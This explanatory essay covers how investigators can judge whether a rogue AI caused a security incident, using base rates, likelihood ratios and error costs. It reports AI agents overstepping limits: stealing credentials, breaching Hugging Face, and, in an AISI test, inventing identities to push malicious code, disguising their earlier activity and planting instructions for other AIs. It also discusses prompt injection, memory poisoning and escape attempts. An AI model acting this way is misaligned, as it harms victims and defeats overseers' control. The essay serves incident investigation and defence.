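# Deciding whether a rogue AI caused an incident: base rates, evidence and the costs of error

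## What must be decided when an incident may be the work of a rogue AI?

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes consequential actions which nobody directing it authorised, whatever its reason. Most people who investigate computer incidents start with an ordinary explanation, one that involves no unauthorised AI action, such as a human attacker, a software fault or a wrong setting. This is sensible because such causes lie behind most incidents, but it can lead to the wrong answer. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human directing the attack. (An agent is a program in which a language model plans, runs commands and uses other software to carry out a task.) Suspecting AI too readily also leads to wrong answers. Investigators therefore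 have to decide how probable each explanation is, given the evidence, and what is worth doing before anyone is sure.

In an invented incident, a company that runs an online booking service discovers on a Monday morning that a machine nobody recognises logged in to its internal network nine times over the weekend, each time with the password of an engineer who was away on holiday. The company also finds that the server holding its customer records went down for forty minutes late on Sunday. It uses AI agents for maintenance, and one of them spent that weekend moving old records to cheaper storage.

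Five explanations fit these facts:

1. A human attacker. Somebody bought or guessed the engineer's password, logged in, and overloaded the server while copying customer records.
2. A human attacker using AI agents. The attacker had the same aim but left the work to software. The agent may have been the attacker's own. It may also have been the company's, if the attacker planted instructions in a document that the agent was going to read, a trick that security researchers call prompt injection.
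3. A fault or misconfiguration. Nobody stole anything. The engineer once typed his own password into a backup program, a colleague moved that program to a new machine on Friday, and the server ran out of disk space.
4. An AI exceeding its authority to finish an assigned task. The storage agent lacked permission to move one batch of records. It found the engineer's password in a file, logged in from a temporary machine that it had set up, and moved so much at once that the server stopped.
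5. An AI working against its operators for ends of its own. The storage agent used the password for something unrelated to storage, such as giving itself access that the company could not easily take away.

### Why "was it AI?" is too coarse a question

The company's managers will want to know whether an AI carried out the incident, but that alone won't tell them whether the AI was rogue. If an attacker used agents for every step of an intrusion, the agents were not rogue, because they did what the person directing them wanted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of how to report security incidents that involve agents, points out that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user. It also lists other possible causes: the data the agent received, a malicious tool, a second agent to which it passed the work, faulty communication between agents,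 or a mistake in how it was deployed.

Even a simple misconfiguration can involve an AI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a price-monitoring agent with bad settings that overwhelms another company's servers with requests. This could be a fault or an AI exceeding its authority. The line between the two is not sharp, and one incident can be both, as when somebody leaves a system unsecured by mistake and an agent enters it.

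These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. For that reason, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the dangers of AI partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Against misuse, where the user is the adversary, they would restrict access to dangerous capabilities and watch for attempts to get at them. Against misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, they propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, treating the system like an untrusted insider. Mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it, call for ordinary safety engineering such as testing. An AI that exceeds its authority to finish a task falls under misalignment if it in some sense knew that its developer would object, and under mistakes otherwise. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that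 their areas overlap.

If the booking company's storage agent overreached to finish its job, the company can mostly fix the problem by changing permissions and instructions. It can take the password out of the file, state what the agent may touch, and give the agent a way to stop and report that it is stuck. If the agent was working against the company, these changes are not enough. The company can't rely on the agent's reports as evidence, has to treat every system it touched as suspect, and needs to tell the developer quickly because other customers are running the same model.

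One way to tell the two apart is to grade the conduct instead of asking for a yes or no. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, scores each case separately on overreach (how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). An agent that borrows a password and records the fact has overreached without deceiving anyone. Twenty-five of the catalogued incidents have elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but it never effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Deception is a worrying sign, but it does not prove that an agent had ends of its own, because an agent may also hide a shortcut so that its task will count as done. An experiment by Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human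 Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, suggests that people do not reliably separate these cases by instinct. Participants' ratings of how far an AI had caused a bank hack did not differ significantly between an AI that chose only the means and one that also chose the goal.

In a bigger incident, the right responses to different culprits can be incompatible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first they were not told who was behind it. If China had done it, participants said, it was an act of war, and the United States should move to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait.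 If terrorists had done it, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, which no government could do while mobilising against China. The exercise was role-play, so it is evidence of what officials would want to know, but not of which response would work. Participants also identified "no-regret" responses that they would take whoever was to blame, including hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Similarly, the booking company could cancel the password, copy the logs somewhere safe and pause the storage agent before it knew the cause.

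### Who acted, and why

Participants in the RAND exercise also wanted a way to find out whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional. That is a separate question from whether an AI agent did it, and Lemieux and Abouzeid, two researchers at Georgetown University, kept the two questions separate in their study of the AI incidents that became public between February and September 2026. For each incident, they rated their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions (actor attribution) and their confidence in the stated reason (causal explanation). They allowed a high rating for causal explanation only where somebody had made a controlled comparison or independently confirmed the reason.

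The table groups the incidents into sixteen rows. Thirteen have a high rating for actor attribution, but only one has a high rating for causal explanation. That row covers pricing agents in economic experiments, where researchers set the conditions.

In the booking company's case, an investigator can find out whether the storage agent made the nine logins by comparing their times with the record of the agent's commands and checking which account set up the unfamiliar machine. If the records exist, that might take a morning, but it won't explain why the agent wanted the password. The agent may have left some written reasoning, such as "this login is needed to finish the transfer". Lemieux and Abouzeid treat such traces as accounts, not as reports of motive, because experiments have found that a model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful to what produced its behaviour. They point to some incidents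 involving Anthropic's own models, in which nobody disputed which models had acted. In July 2026, Anthropic explained these incidents mainly as operational failures, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion.

Finding the cause takes something closer to an experiment. The company could rerun the storage agent many times on the same job, but with permission to move every record. If the agent now leaves the password alone, the blocked task probably explains the theft. If it still takes the password, the blocked task does not explain the theft, and the more alarming explanation becomes more likely. The rerun is informative only if it reproduces the information the agent had that weekend, and investigators can get this wrong without noticing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026),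 a survey, explains that an agent's visible behaviour depends on its training, the memories it retrieves, the task and the output of its tools, so people who look only at a log of its final actions can easily blame the wrong one. It cites a study in which poisoned shared memory made a model look misaligned. At the booking company, the equivalent would be an outsider planting a false note in the storage agent's memory, in which case the agent would have taken the password without having gone rogue.

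Actor attribution is also harder than those thirteen high ratings suggest. Lemieux and Abouzeid could include only departures that somebody had noticed and disclosed, so their table omits any incident in which nobody recognised the AI's role. For most of the departures they included, the source was the developer, who had the logs. They also left out human-directed misuse.

A victim dealing with somebody else's agent is much worse off. According to Chocron and colleagues, the victim sees the harmful actions and the network traffic, while the company that hosts the model has logs tied to a customer account but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. They propose linking the two sets of evidence with a canary, a distinctive piece of text such as an unusual reference code. An authorised investigator puts it where the agent will read it, then asks the hosting company to search a narrow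 window of its logs for the same text. In their tests, detection was nearly perfect when the operator was not trying to evade it. But the method works only while the agent is still active and reading, and it does not cover models that operators run on their own machines. Even when it succeeds, it identifies only an account and does not show whether the account's owner wanted the intrusion.

### Probabilities and errors

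Investigators can rarely be certain about either question, so they need a way to express degrees of confidence. The basic terms can be defined in words, and all the numbers that follow are illustrations.

A base rate is the share of incidents of a given kind that have a given cause. Suppose a rogue AI caused 5 of 1,000 incidents in which someone or something logged in with another person's password. The base rate is then 5 in 1,000. The set of incidents counted is the reference class, and changing it can change the base rate a great deal. Among incidents at companies where an AI agent was working on the affected server at the time, the figure might be 50 in 1,000. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and it sorted the facts into means, motive and opportunity.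 Using the same headings is one sensible way to choose a reference class. The storage agent could run login commands (means), had a blocked task (motive) and could reach the password (opportunity). A company whose only AI drafts marketing emails should use a different reference class.

The prior is the probability that an investigator gives to a cause before looking at the evidence of this particular incident, and a base rate is the natural source for it. The posterior is the probability after taking that evidence into account. What moves the one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. (Bayes' rule is the formula that combines them.)

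Suppose the intruder's commands arrived less than a second apart all night. Perhaps 80 in 100 intrusions by an overreaching agent look like that, compared with 4 in 100 by a person typing. The likelihood ratio is 20, which is strong evidence against a person typing. But about 80 in 100 intrusions by an attacker who uses agents would show the same pace, so the ratio between an overreaching agent and that attacker is 1. The pace therefore doesn't help distinguish a rogue AI from an agent following a criminal's instructions. It might help to know that the storage agent opened a file containing the password an hour before the first login.

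Investigators who must reach a verdict can make two kinds of error. A miss is failing to recognise that a rogue AI caused the incident, and a false alarm is attributing the incident to a rogue AI when something else caused it.

| | Investigators conclude that a rogue AI did it | Investigators settle on an ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **A rogue AI caused the incident** | Correct. The company contains the agent and warns the developer. | Miss. The agent keeps its access. The company's customers pay, as do other organisations that run the same model and anyone who takes the blame in the agent's place. |
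| **Something else caused the incident** | False alarm. The attacker or the fault is still there. The customers pay again, as do the developer, the people who relied on the agent, and whoever later ignores a true warning. | Correct. The company shuts out the attacker or repairs the fault. |

If managers at the booking company miss a rogue agent, their response might still look competent. They change the engineer's password, question him and close the case, and the following weekend the storage agent finds another password. After a false alarm, they switch off their agents and feel safer while a thief who still has access keeps copying records. In both cases much of the harm falls on customers, who had no part in the decision. The people who decide also have their own interests. Blaming an outsider spares the company from admitting that its own agent went rogue, and blaming the agent may protect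 the manager who allowed a password to be kept in a file.

But the table treats an AI that exceeds its authority and an AI that works against its operators as the same thing, so it counts investigators who confuse the two as correct. Suppose the managers decide that the storage agent was merely overeager, tighten one permission and put it back to work. If the agent was actually working against its operators, the managers have correctly identified it as the cause but left it running.

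## How does a low base rate weaken good evidence?

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which set the number of incidents with a given cause against the number without it. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one incident with the cause for every four without it, which is a probability of 1 in 5. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that for every incident caused by a rogue AI, 1,000 have an ordinary explanation. The prior odds are then 1 to 1,000. Investigators find evidence that is 100 times more likely under a rogue AI than under an ordinary explanation. Multiplying the prior odds by 100 gives odds of 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10, so the probability that a rogue AI caused the incident is 1 in 11, about 9%.

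Counting incidents shows why strong evidence can still leave a rogue AI an unlikely cause. Suppose a rogue AI caused one of 1,001 incidents, and the evidence always appears in that one and also appears in 1% of the others. It then appears in 11 incidents, ten of them ordinary. The evidence has ruled out 990 incidents and raised the probability of a rogue AI from 0.1% to about 9%. The probability is still low because ordinary incidents are so numerous that even 1% of them outnumber the one caused by a rogue AI.

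With the same prior, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives even odds, or 50%. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which takes a ratio of 19,000. Evidence that strong could appear in no more than about one ordinary incident in 19,000, and hardly any company has records of enough comparable incidents to check that a single clue is that rare. If the prior odds were 1 to 100, a ratio of 1,900 would be enough, so the strength of evidence needed depends heavily on how common rogue AI incidents are.

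### What an intrusion alarm means

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone had to investigate AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines how often an alarm from an intrusion detection system signals a real intrusion. Its example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. If every ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

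Axelsson's "false alarm rate" is the share of harmless events that set off the alarm. If the detector catches every intrusion and goes off for only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, the site gets two true alarms and one false one on an average day, so about 66% of alarms are true. (The 1999 text prints this as "0.66%", a slip, because it later calls the result about two thirds.) If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure drops to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but goes off for 1 in 1,000 harmless events, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are true.

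The odds form shows why the false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. An alarm's likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 70% to the maximum of 100% multiplies the ratio by only about 1.4, but the false alarm rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, which raises the ratio by the same factor. Axelsson's prior odds of an intrusion are about 1 to 50,000, so an alarm that is 1,000 times more likely during an intrusion than otherwise raises them only to about 1 to 50.

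In the longer 2000 version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only 15% to 0.15% of their alarms would have been correct at his imaginary site. A few came close to meeting the requirement, but he doubted that their results would carry over to real networks. Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the fallacy "remains in effect" and that there was still no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails.

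Axelsson assumed the figure of two intrusions a day, and he called his probabilities subjective. His numbers also don't transfer directly to an incident investigation, which begins when something has already gone wrong, whereas his detector checks everything that happens on a network. But an investigator still has to ask how often any supposed sign of a rogue AI turns up when there is no rogue AI.

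### Weighing several explanations at once

The calculations so far have compared only two possibilities, but Axelsson noted that a detector has to distinguish many kinds of intrusion. The general form of Bayes' rule can handle more than two. For each explanation, investigators multiply the prior by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. They then divide each result by the sum of all the results. The explanations must not overlap, so a mixed case has to be listed as a separate explanation.

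The table applies this to the earlier example of the booking company, using invented numbers. The first clue is the rapid pace of the intruder's commands. The second is that the storage agent opened the file containing the engineer's password before the first login. The chances for the second clue apply only to incidents that show the first.

| Explanation | Incidents per 1,000 | Chance of the fast commands | Probability after the first clue | Chance that the agent opened the file | Probability after both clues |
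|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacker at a keyboard | 600 | 4% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Human attacker using AI agents | 100 | 80% | 35% | 5% | 44% |
| Fault or misconfiguration | 295 | 40% | 52% | 1% | 13% |
| AI exceeding its authority | 4 | 80% | 1.4% | 90% | 32% |
| AI working for ends of its own | 1 | 80% | 0.4% | 90% | 8% |

In the second row, 80% of 100 incidents is 80. The same multiplication over all five rows gives a total of 226, and 80 out of 226 is 35%.

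The speed of the commands is strong evidence against a person typing them, but it raises the combined probability of the two rogue explanations only from 0.5% to 1.8%. The probability of an attacker at a keyboard falls from 60% to 11%, and nearly all of the difference goes to an attacker using AI agents and to a fault, because a misplaced backup program also works at machine speed. The opened file is much more informative and raises the rogue explanations to about 40%. An attacker using AI agents remains slightly more likely, because planted instructions could have made the company's own agent open the file. The next step is to search the material the agent had read for such instructions.

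Neither clue changes the odds between the two rogue explanations, which stay at 4 to 1. Only evidence about why the agent acted could change them, and Lemieux and Abouzeid usually found such evidence much weaker than the evidence that an agent had acted.

The speed of an attack reveals little about who is in charge. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at several operations per second for sustained periods. Anthropic took this speed as proof that an autonomous model was doing the work and not just advising a person. But people had chosen the targets, and they approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data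 to take. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. A victim who saw only the traffic could have ruled out a person typing, but would have had no sign of the operator's involvement.

Security practitioners also distrust timing because it is easy to mimic. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave. They rated continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a low-value clue. The specialists preferred clues in the system's output, such as work far beyond what a task requires or the skills of a state hacking team applied to a trivial goal. The second could help separate a rogue agent from an attacker's agent, since a criminal seldom uses great skill on something worthless. These are expert opinions, and Bollinger and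 colleagues had no confirmed case to test them on when they published in June 2026.

### Clues that share a source

Two clues with likelihood ratios of 20 and 30 have a combined ratio of 600 only if they are independent under each explanation. Otherwise, investigators who multiply the ratios count the same evidence twice.

Suppose that the booking company's intruder sent commands rapidly, worked all night without a break and left almost identical gaps between logins. Each of these clues might be 20 times more likely from a rogue agent than from a person typing. But all three follow from the fact that a program was sending the commands, and programs that send commands quickly usually also work through the night and keep regular time. The second and third clues therefore add almost nothing to the first, and the combined ratio stays near 20. If the prior odds of a rogue agent against a person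 are 1 to 1,000, the posterior probability of a rogue agent is about 2%. Multiplying the three ratios as if the clues were independent would give 8,000 and a posterior of 89%. To combine clues properly, investigators have to look only at cases that already show the first clue and ask how much more likely the second is from a rogue agent than from a person.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned a robbery conviction partly because of this mistake. Witnesses had seen a blonde woman with a ponytail leave in a partly yellow car driven by a man with a beard and a moustache. The prosecutor assigned a frequency to each of six such traits, multiplied the frequencies and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would have all six. He had no evidence for the frequencies, and the traits were not independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches.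 The court observed that multiplying the frequencies of dependent traits exaggerates how rare the combination is, even when every frequency is exact.

Testing whether clues are independent is hard. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a preprint, studied a forum for AI agents where posts declaring hostility to humanity had drawn worldwide attention. The agents were set to wake at regular intervals, so Li took regular posting as a sign that an agent was running by itself and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting it. Li also looked for signs of human involvement in the posts' content, such as advertising language, and found no significant association between those signs and the timing. Li concluded that timing and content captured different dimensions of human involvement.

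Irregular timing and advertising language showed no association across the accounts, but Bayes' rule needs clues that are independent within each explanation. If both were good signs of a person giving the orders, accounts with one would tend to have the other, because they share a cause. The lack of association suggests that at least one is a weak sign. Li therefore relied mainly on what happened after a 44-hour shutdown, when the agents' operators had to reconnect them by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

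Clues also depend on one another when they come from the same record. If an intruder could alter the booking company's server log, every clue in that log could be false for the same reason. Reading more of a record doesn't help if it fits two causes equally well. In *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), one log-based method wrongly identified the model as the cause of all 64 failures that came from tampered memory. It would be more useful for the booking company to compare its log with the hosting provider's record of who set up the unfamiliar machine and the AI developer's record of the agent's session, because an intruder who had altered one of these probably couldn't have altered the others.

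### Reading the evidence backwards

Even if most AI intrusions share a feature, most intrusions with that feature may have other causes. In the booking company's table, 80% of the incidents caused by a rogue AI involve fast commands. But out of 1,000 incidents, about 226 involve fast commands, and a rogue AI caused only about four of those, which is less than 2%. Mistaking the first percentage for the second is called the inverse fallacy.

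Axelsson uses a medical test to introduce the problem. The test is 99% accurate, and the disease it detects affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

The prosecutor in the Collins case made this mistake as well as the other one. He estimated that 1 in 12 million couples would have the six traits, and treated that figure as the chance that the defendants were innocent. The Supreme Court of California calculated that, even if his figure was right, the chance that at least one other couple matched the description was more than 40%.

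Readers of the hostile posts on the agents' forum could make the same error. An AI that had turned against people might well publish a manifesto, but that doesn't mean a manifesto probably comes from such an AI. Li traced six viral phenomena on the forum to their first posters and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's own design, and one was mixed. Posting rhythm is only indirect evidence of human involvement, so these findings don't prove that people wrote the posts, but they do make the posts poor evidence of hostile machines.

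The fallacy can favour an ordinary explanation just as easily, such as a thief using a stolen password. A weekend login does little to distinguish a thief from a maintenance agent that works every day, because the agent logs in at weekends too. The login can still look like a thief's, because thieves often log in at weekends, when nobody is watching.

### Finding the first case

Basing priors on past cases can make the first incident caused by a rogue AI hard to identify. An investigator who has handled 1,000 intrusions and attributed none of them to a rogue AI gives that explanation almost no weight when she investigates the next one. She finds another explanation and counts the intrusion as one more ordinary case, so her low prior then rests partly on her own earlier verdicts.

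Several independent clues can overcome a low base rate. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, three independent clues with likelihood ratios of 30 each give a combined ratio of 27,000 and a posterior probability of about 96%. A single clue is limited by the chance that it is false. If an attacker would forge a certain log entry in 1 of 200 intrusions, the entry can't have a ratio above 200, however damning it looks, so a strong case usually needs evidence from several places.

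Investigators had such evidence in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from end to end, but Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. Four days later, while investigating an alert about OpenAI's own agents, OpenAI's responders examined files from an outside storage account the agents had been using. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they found Hugging Face credentials there, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

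Two unrelated incidents would hardly ever match in all these ways, so the combined likelihood ratio was very large. But it was smaller than the product of the separate ratios, because the credentials were in that same storage account and so the two clues partly overlap. Neither company could have made the match alone. Chocron and colleagues point out that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible from the attack traffic. OpenAI also knew what it had assigned the agents to do, and without that knowledge the same traces would have fitted an attacker using OpenAI's systems.

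The objection is right, however, that strong evidence helps only if somebody looks for it. An investigator who never suspects a rogue AI would be correct in 1,000 of the 1,001 incidents in the first illustration, but would miss the only one that a rogue AI caused. Her good record would therefore not show that she could recognise a first case. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for ordinary alarms, where acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. A posterior of 9% is too low for a verdict, but it may well be high enough to justify saving the agent's logs before they are overwritten.

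No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. An investigator who started with that prior would have to keep believing that something else was responsible, even after reading the stolen password in the agent's own command history. A record without any rogue AI cases does not justify such certainty. If a rogue AI caused 1 in 1,000 incidents, there would still be about a 37% chance of finding no cases among 1,000 incidents.

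Few investigators would assign a cause a probability of zero, but leaving it off the list has the same effect. Hugging Face wondered whether the attacker's agents ran on a "jailbroken" commercial model, one tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or on a model that anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both possibilities assume an attacker, but the main cause was an unreleased model that its own developer was testing.

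*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives a fuller list of causes for AI incidents. The list includes data poisoning, prompt injection, jailbreaks and several other forms of tampering, as well as gradual changes in a model's behaviour. It also includes harm done by a model that was working as intended and not under attack, so investigators need not assume an adversary. But it has no clear place for an agent that knowingly exceeded its orders.

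The booking company's list also has a gap. Both of its rogue explanations concern the company's own storage agent, and neither covers a rogue agent belonging to somebody else. Suppose the company had reserved 10 in every 1,000 for unlisted causes, and then learned that the unfamiliar machine belonged to an AI developer it had never dealt with. If that discovery had a 1 in 1,000 chance under each listed explanation and a 1 in 10 chance under the unlisted ones, the reserve would rise from 1% to about 50%. Without the reserve, the company would still be dividing 100% among its original five explanations. The size of the reserve has to be a judgement, because nobody can calculate how likely the evidence is under a cause that nobody has described. Once the evidence favours an unlisted cause, investigators can describe it, add it to the list and look for evidence that distinguishes it from the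 others.

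## How common are incidents caused by AI acting on its own?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of computer incidents that a rogue AI causes. The registers of known cases hold between a few dozen and a couple of hundred entries, far fewer than the number of ordinary attacks. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, the criminal group Akira alone has hit more than 250 organisations. CTV News cites an IBM estimate that AI drove one in four data breaches between February 2025 and March 2026, and an FBI figure of more than $893 million lost to AI-related scams in a year, but it attributes both to people using AI. Counting software faults and wrong settings would raise the number of ordinary incidents further.

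Even among AI incidents, those in which an agent did damage without an attacker seem to be a small minority. The newsletter writer mrdecentralize (2026) reports that Cyera, a security company, analysed 7,200 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, and counts 188 cases in which an autonomous agent did damage without an attacker. If the 188 all come from the 7,200, they make up about 2.6%. Some of the 188 may not involve a rogue AI either. For example, an agent can delete the wrong database because somebody gave it the wrong name.

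### What the registers count

The totals depend heavily on which incidents each register includes. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, gives the total for the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, and IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the total for the security company Manifold's ledger. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tracks attacks in which the attackers used AI.

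| Register | Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 44 | Report of May 2026 | Agents acting clearly against the user's intention |
| Lemieux and Abouzeid | 18 | February to September 2026 | Agents departing from a rule, including in simulations |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 | 2022 to October 2026 | Incidents involving autonomous agents, such as deletions and intrusions |
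| Manifold | 59 | July 2025 to September 2026 | Harmful actions that an agent's operator did not intend |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | 289 | January 2023 to November 2026 | Attacks with stated or suspected use of AI |

METR took 18 of its 44 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models, and two came anonymously from AI companies. Anthropic's openness accounts for nearly half the catalogue, so its share doesn't show that its models misbehave more than others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* repeated the figure of 44 after the July intrusion, but METR had compiled it before then.

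Lemieux and Abouzeid collected 18 incidents, each with a primary source they could consult, such as a developer's disclosure or a victim's own account. They left out cases known only from the press. They counted each departure from a rule by one agent or one coordinated group as one incident, so a break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents counts once. Only one row of their table concerns an agent in ordinary deployment, and most of the others come from training, testing or experiments. They warn that their collection can't show how common such conduct is, because it contains no cases in which nothing went wrong and almost no information on how many agents were running.

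*AI Hacking Incidents* has the largest total but is the least useful for counting rogue AIs, because it grades attacks by how much of the work the AI carried out. The AI assisted a person in 197 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran on its own in 25, but even in those 25 it may have been following a criminal's orders. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, an entry in a public incident monitor, has a similar weakness, since it attributes the breach to "malfunction or misuse" without distinguishing between them.

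Registers that agree on the facts can still count them differently. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a British government test in which the testers counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates harm that an agent did to a real party from harm that a researcher showed was possible, because a total that mixes them means little. A common definition might help. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, three American agencies defined a "control incident" on 16 October 2026. The term covers significant actions by highly capable agents that break task or human-oversight limits without direction from an operator or adversary. But the agencies wrote the definition mainly for training and testing, and adopting it is voluntary.

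The count is far higher under a looser definition. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), these include failed attempts and tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Very few would have reached an investigator at another company.

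### A test with a known number of runs

One source in Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection, the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does give the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong. In July 2026, AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks, and some of them turned to the real internet instead.

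AISI ran seven models on an existing simulated network and a new one, 122 runs in all, to compare the two networks. In a typical exercise of this kind, an agent has to work through many steps without help to find a protected piece of data. AISI isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most that the models could do.

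AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Assuming each run used a single model, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in their 44 runs. The overall 8% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model.

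In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run the files, and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

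Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents. An agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts and public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left. Because one run could influence the next, the ten runs are weaker evidence of how often agents misbehave than ten independent runs would be.

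AISI's own mistakes also contributed. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people. But faulty prompts can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Even if it didn't recognise this, that may not be the only reason it acted as it did. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that when Anthropic reviewed the case, it found Mythos 5 very hard to turn away from the attack, even after telling the model that it was dealing with real developers.

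### From test runs to real incidents

It would be wrong to conclude from this test that a rogue AI causes 8% of incidents. AISI measured how many test runs led to an unauthorised action. An investigator needs to know how many incidents have a rogue AI behind them, and that also depends on how many agents are running and how many ordinary incidents occur:

share of incidents caused by rogue AI = (runs × rate per run) ÷ (runs × rate per run + ordinary incidents)

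Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month, one task in 100,000 leads to a rogue AI incident, and the company also has 20 ordinary incidents a month. It can expect 0.1 rogue AI incidents a month, or about 0.5% of the total. An AI developer with the same rate per task and the same number of ordinary incidents, but 1,000,000 tasks a month, can expect ten, or a third of its total. If the first company used AISI's 8% as its rate, it would expect about 800 rogue AI incidents a month. That estimate is probably too high, since the company would have noticed so many incidents.

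The rate per run also varies widely with the conditions. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an OpenAI result in which running agents inside the software used for its products reduced the rate a hundredfold. They also report that when Anthropic repeated some of its own hacking exercises, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape the test environment in 1.5% of tests where it could not complete the task any other way. None of these is a rate for everyday use. But large AI companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so an action that is rare in any one run can still happen often at the company doing the testing. At 1.5%, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

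### Choosing the reference class

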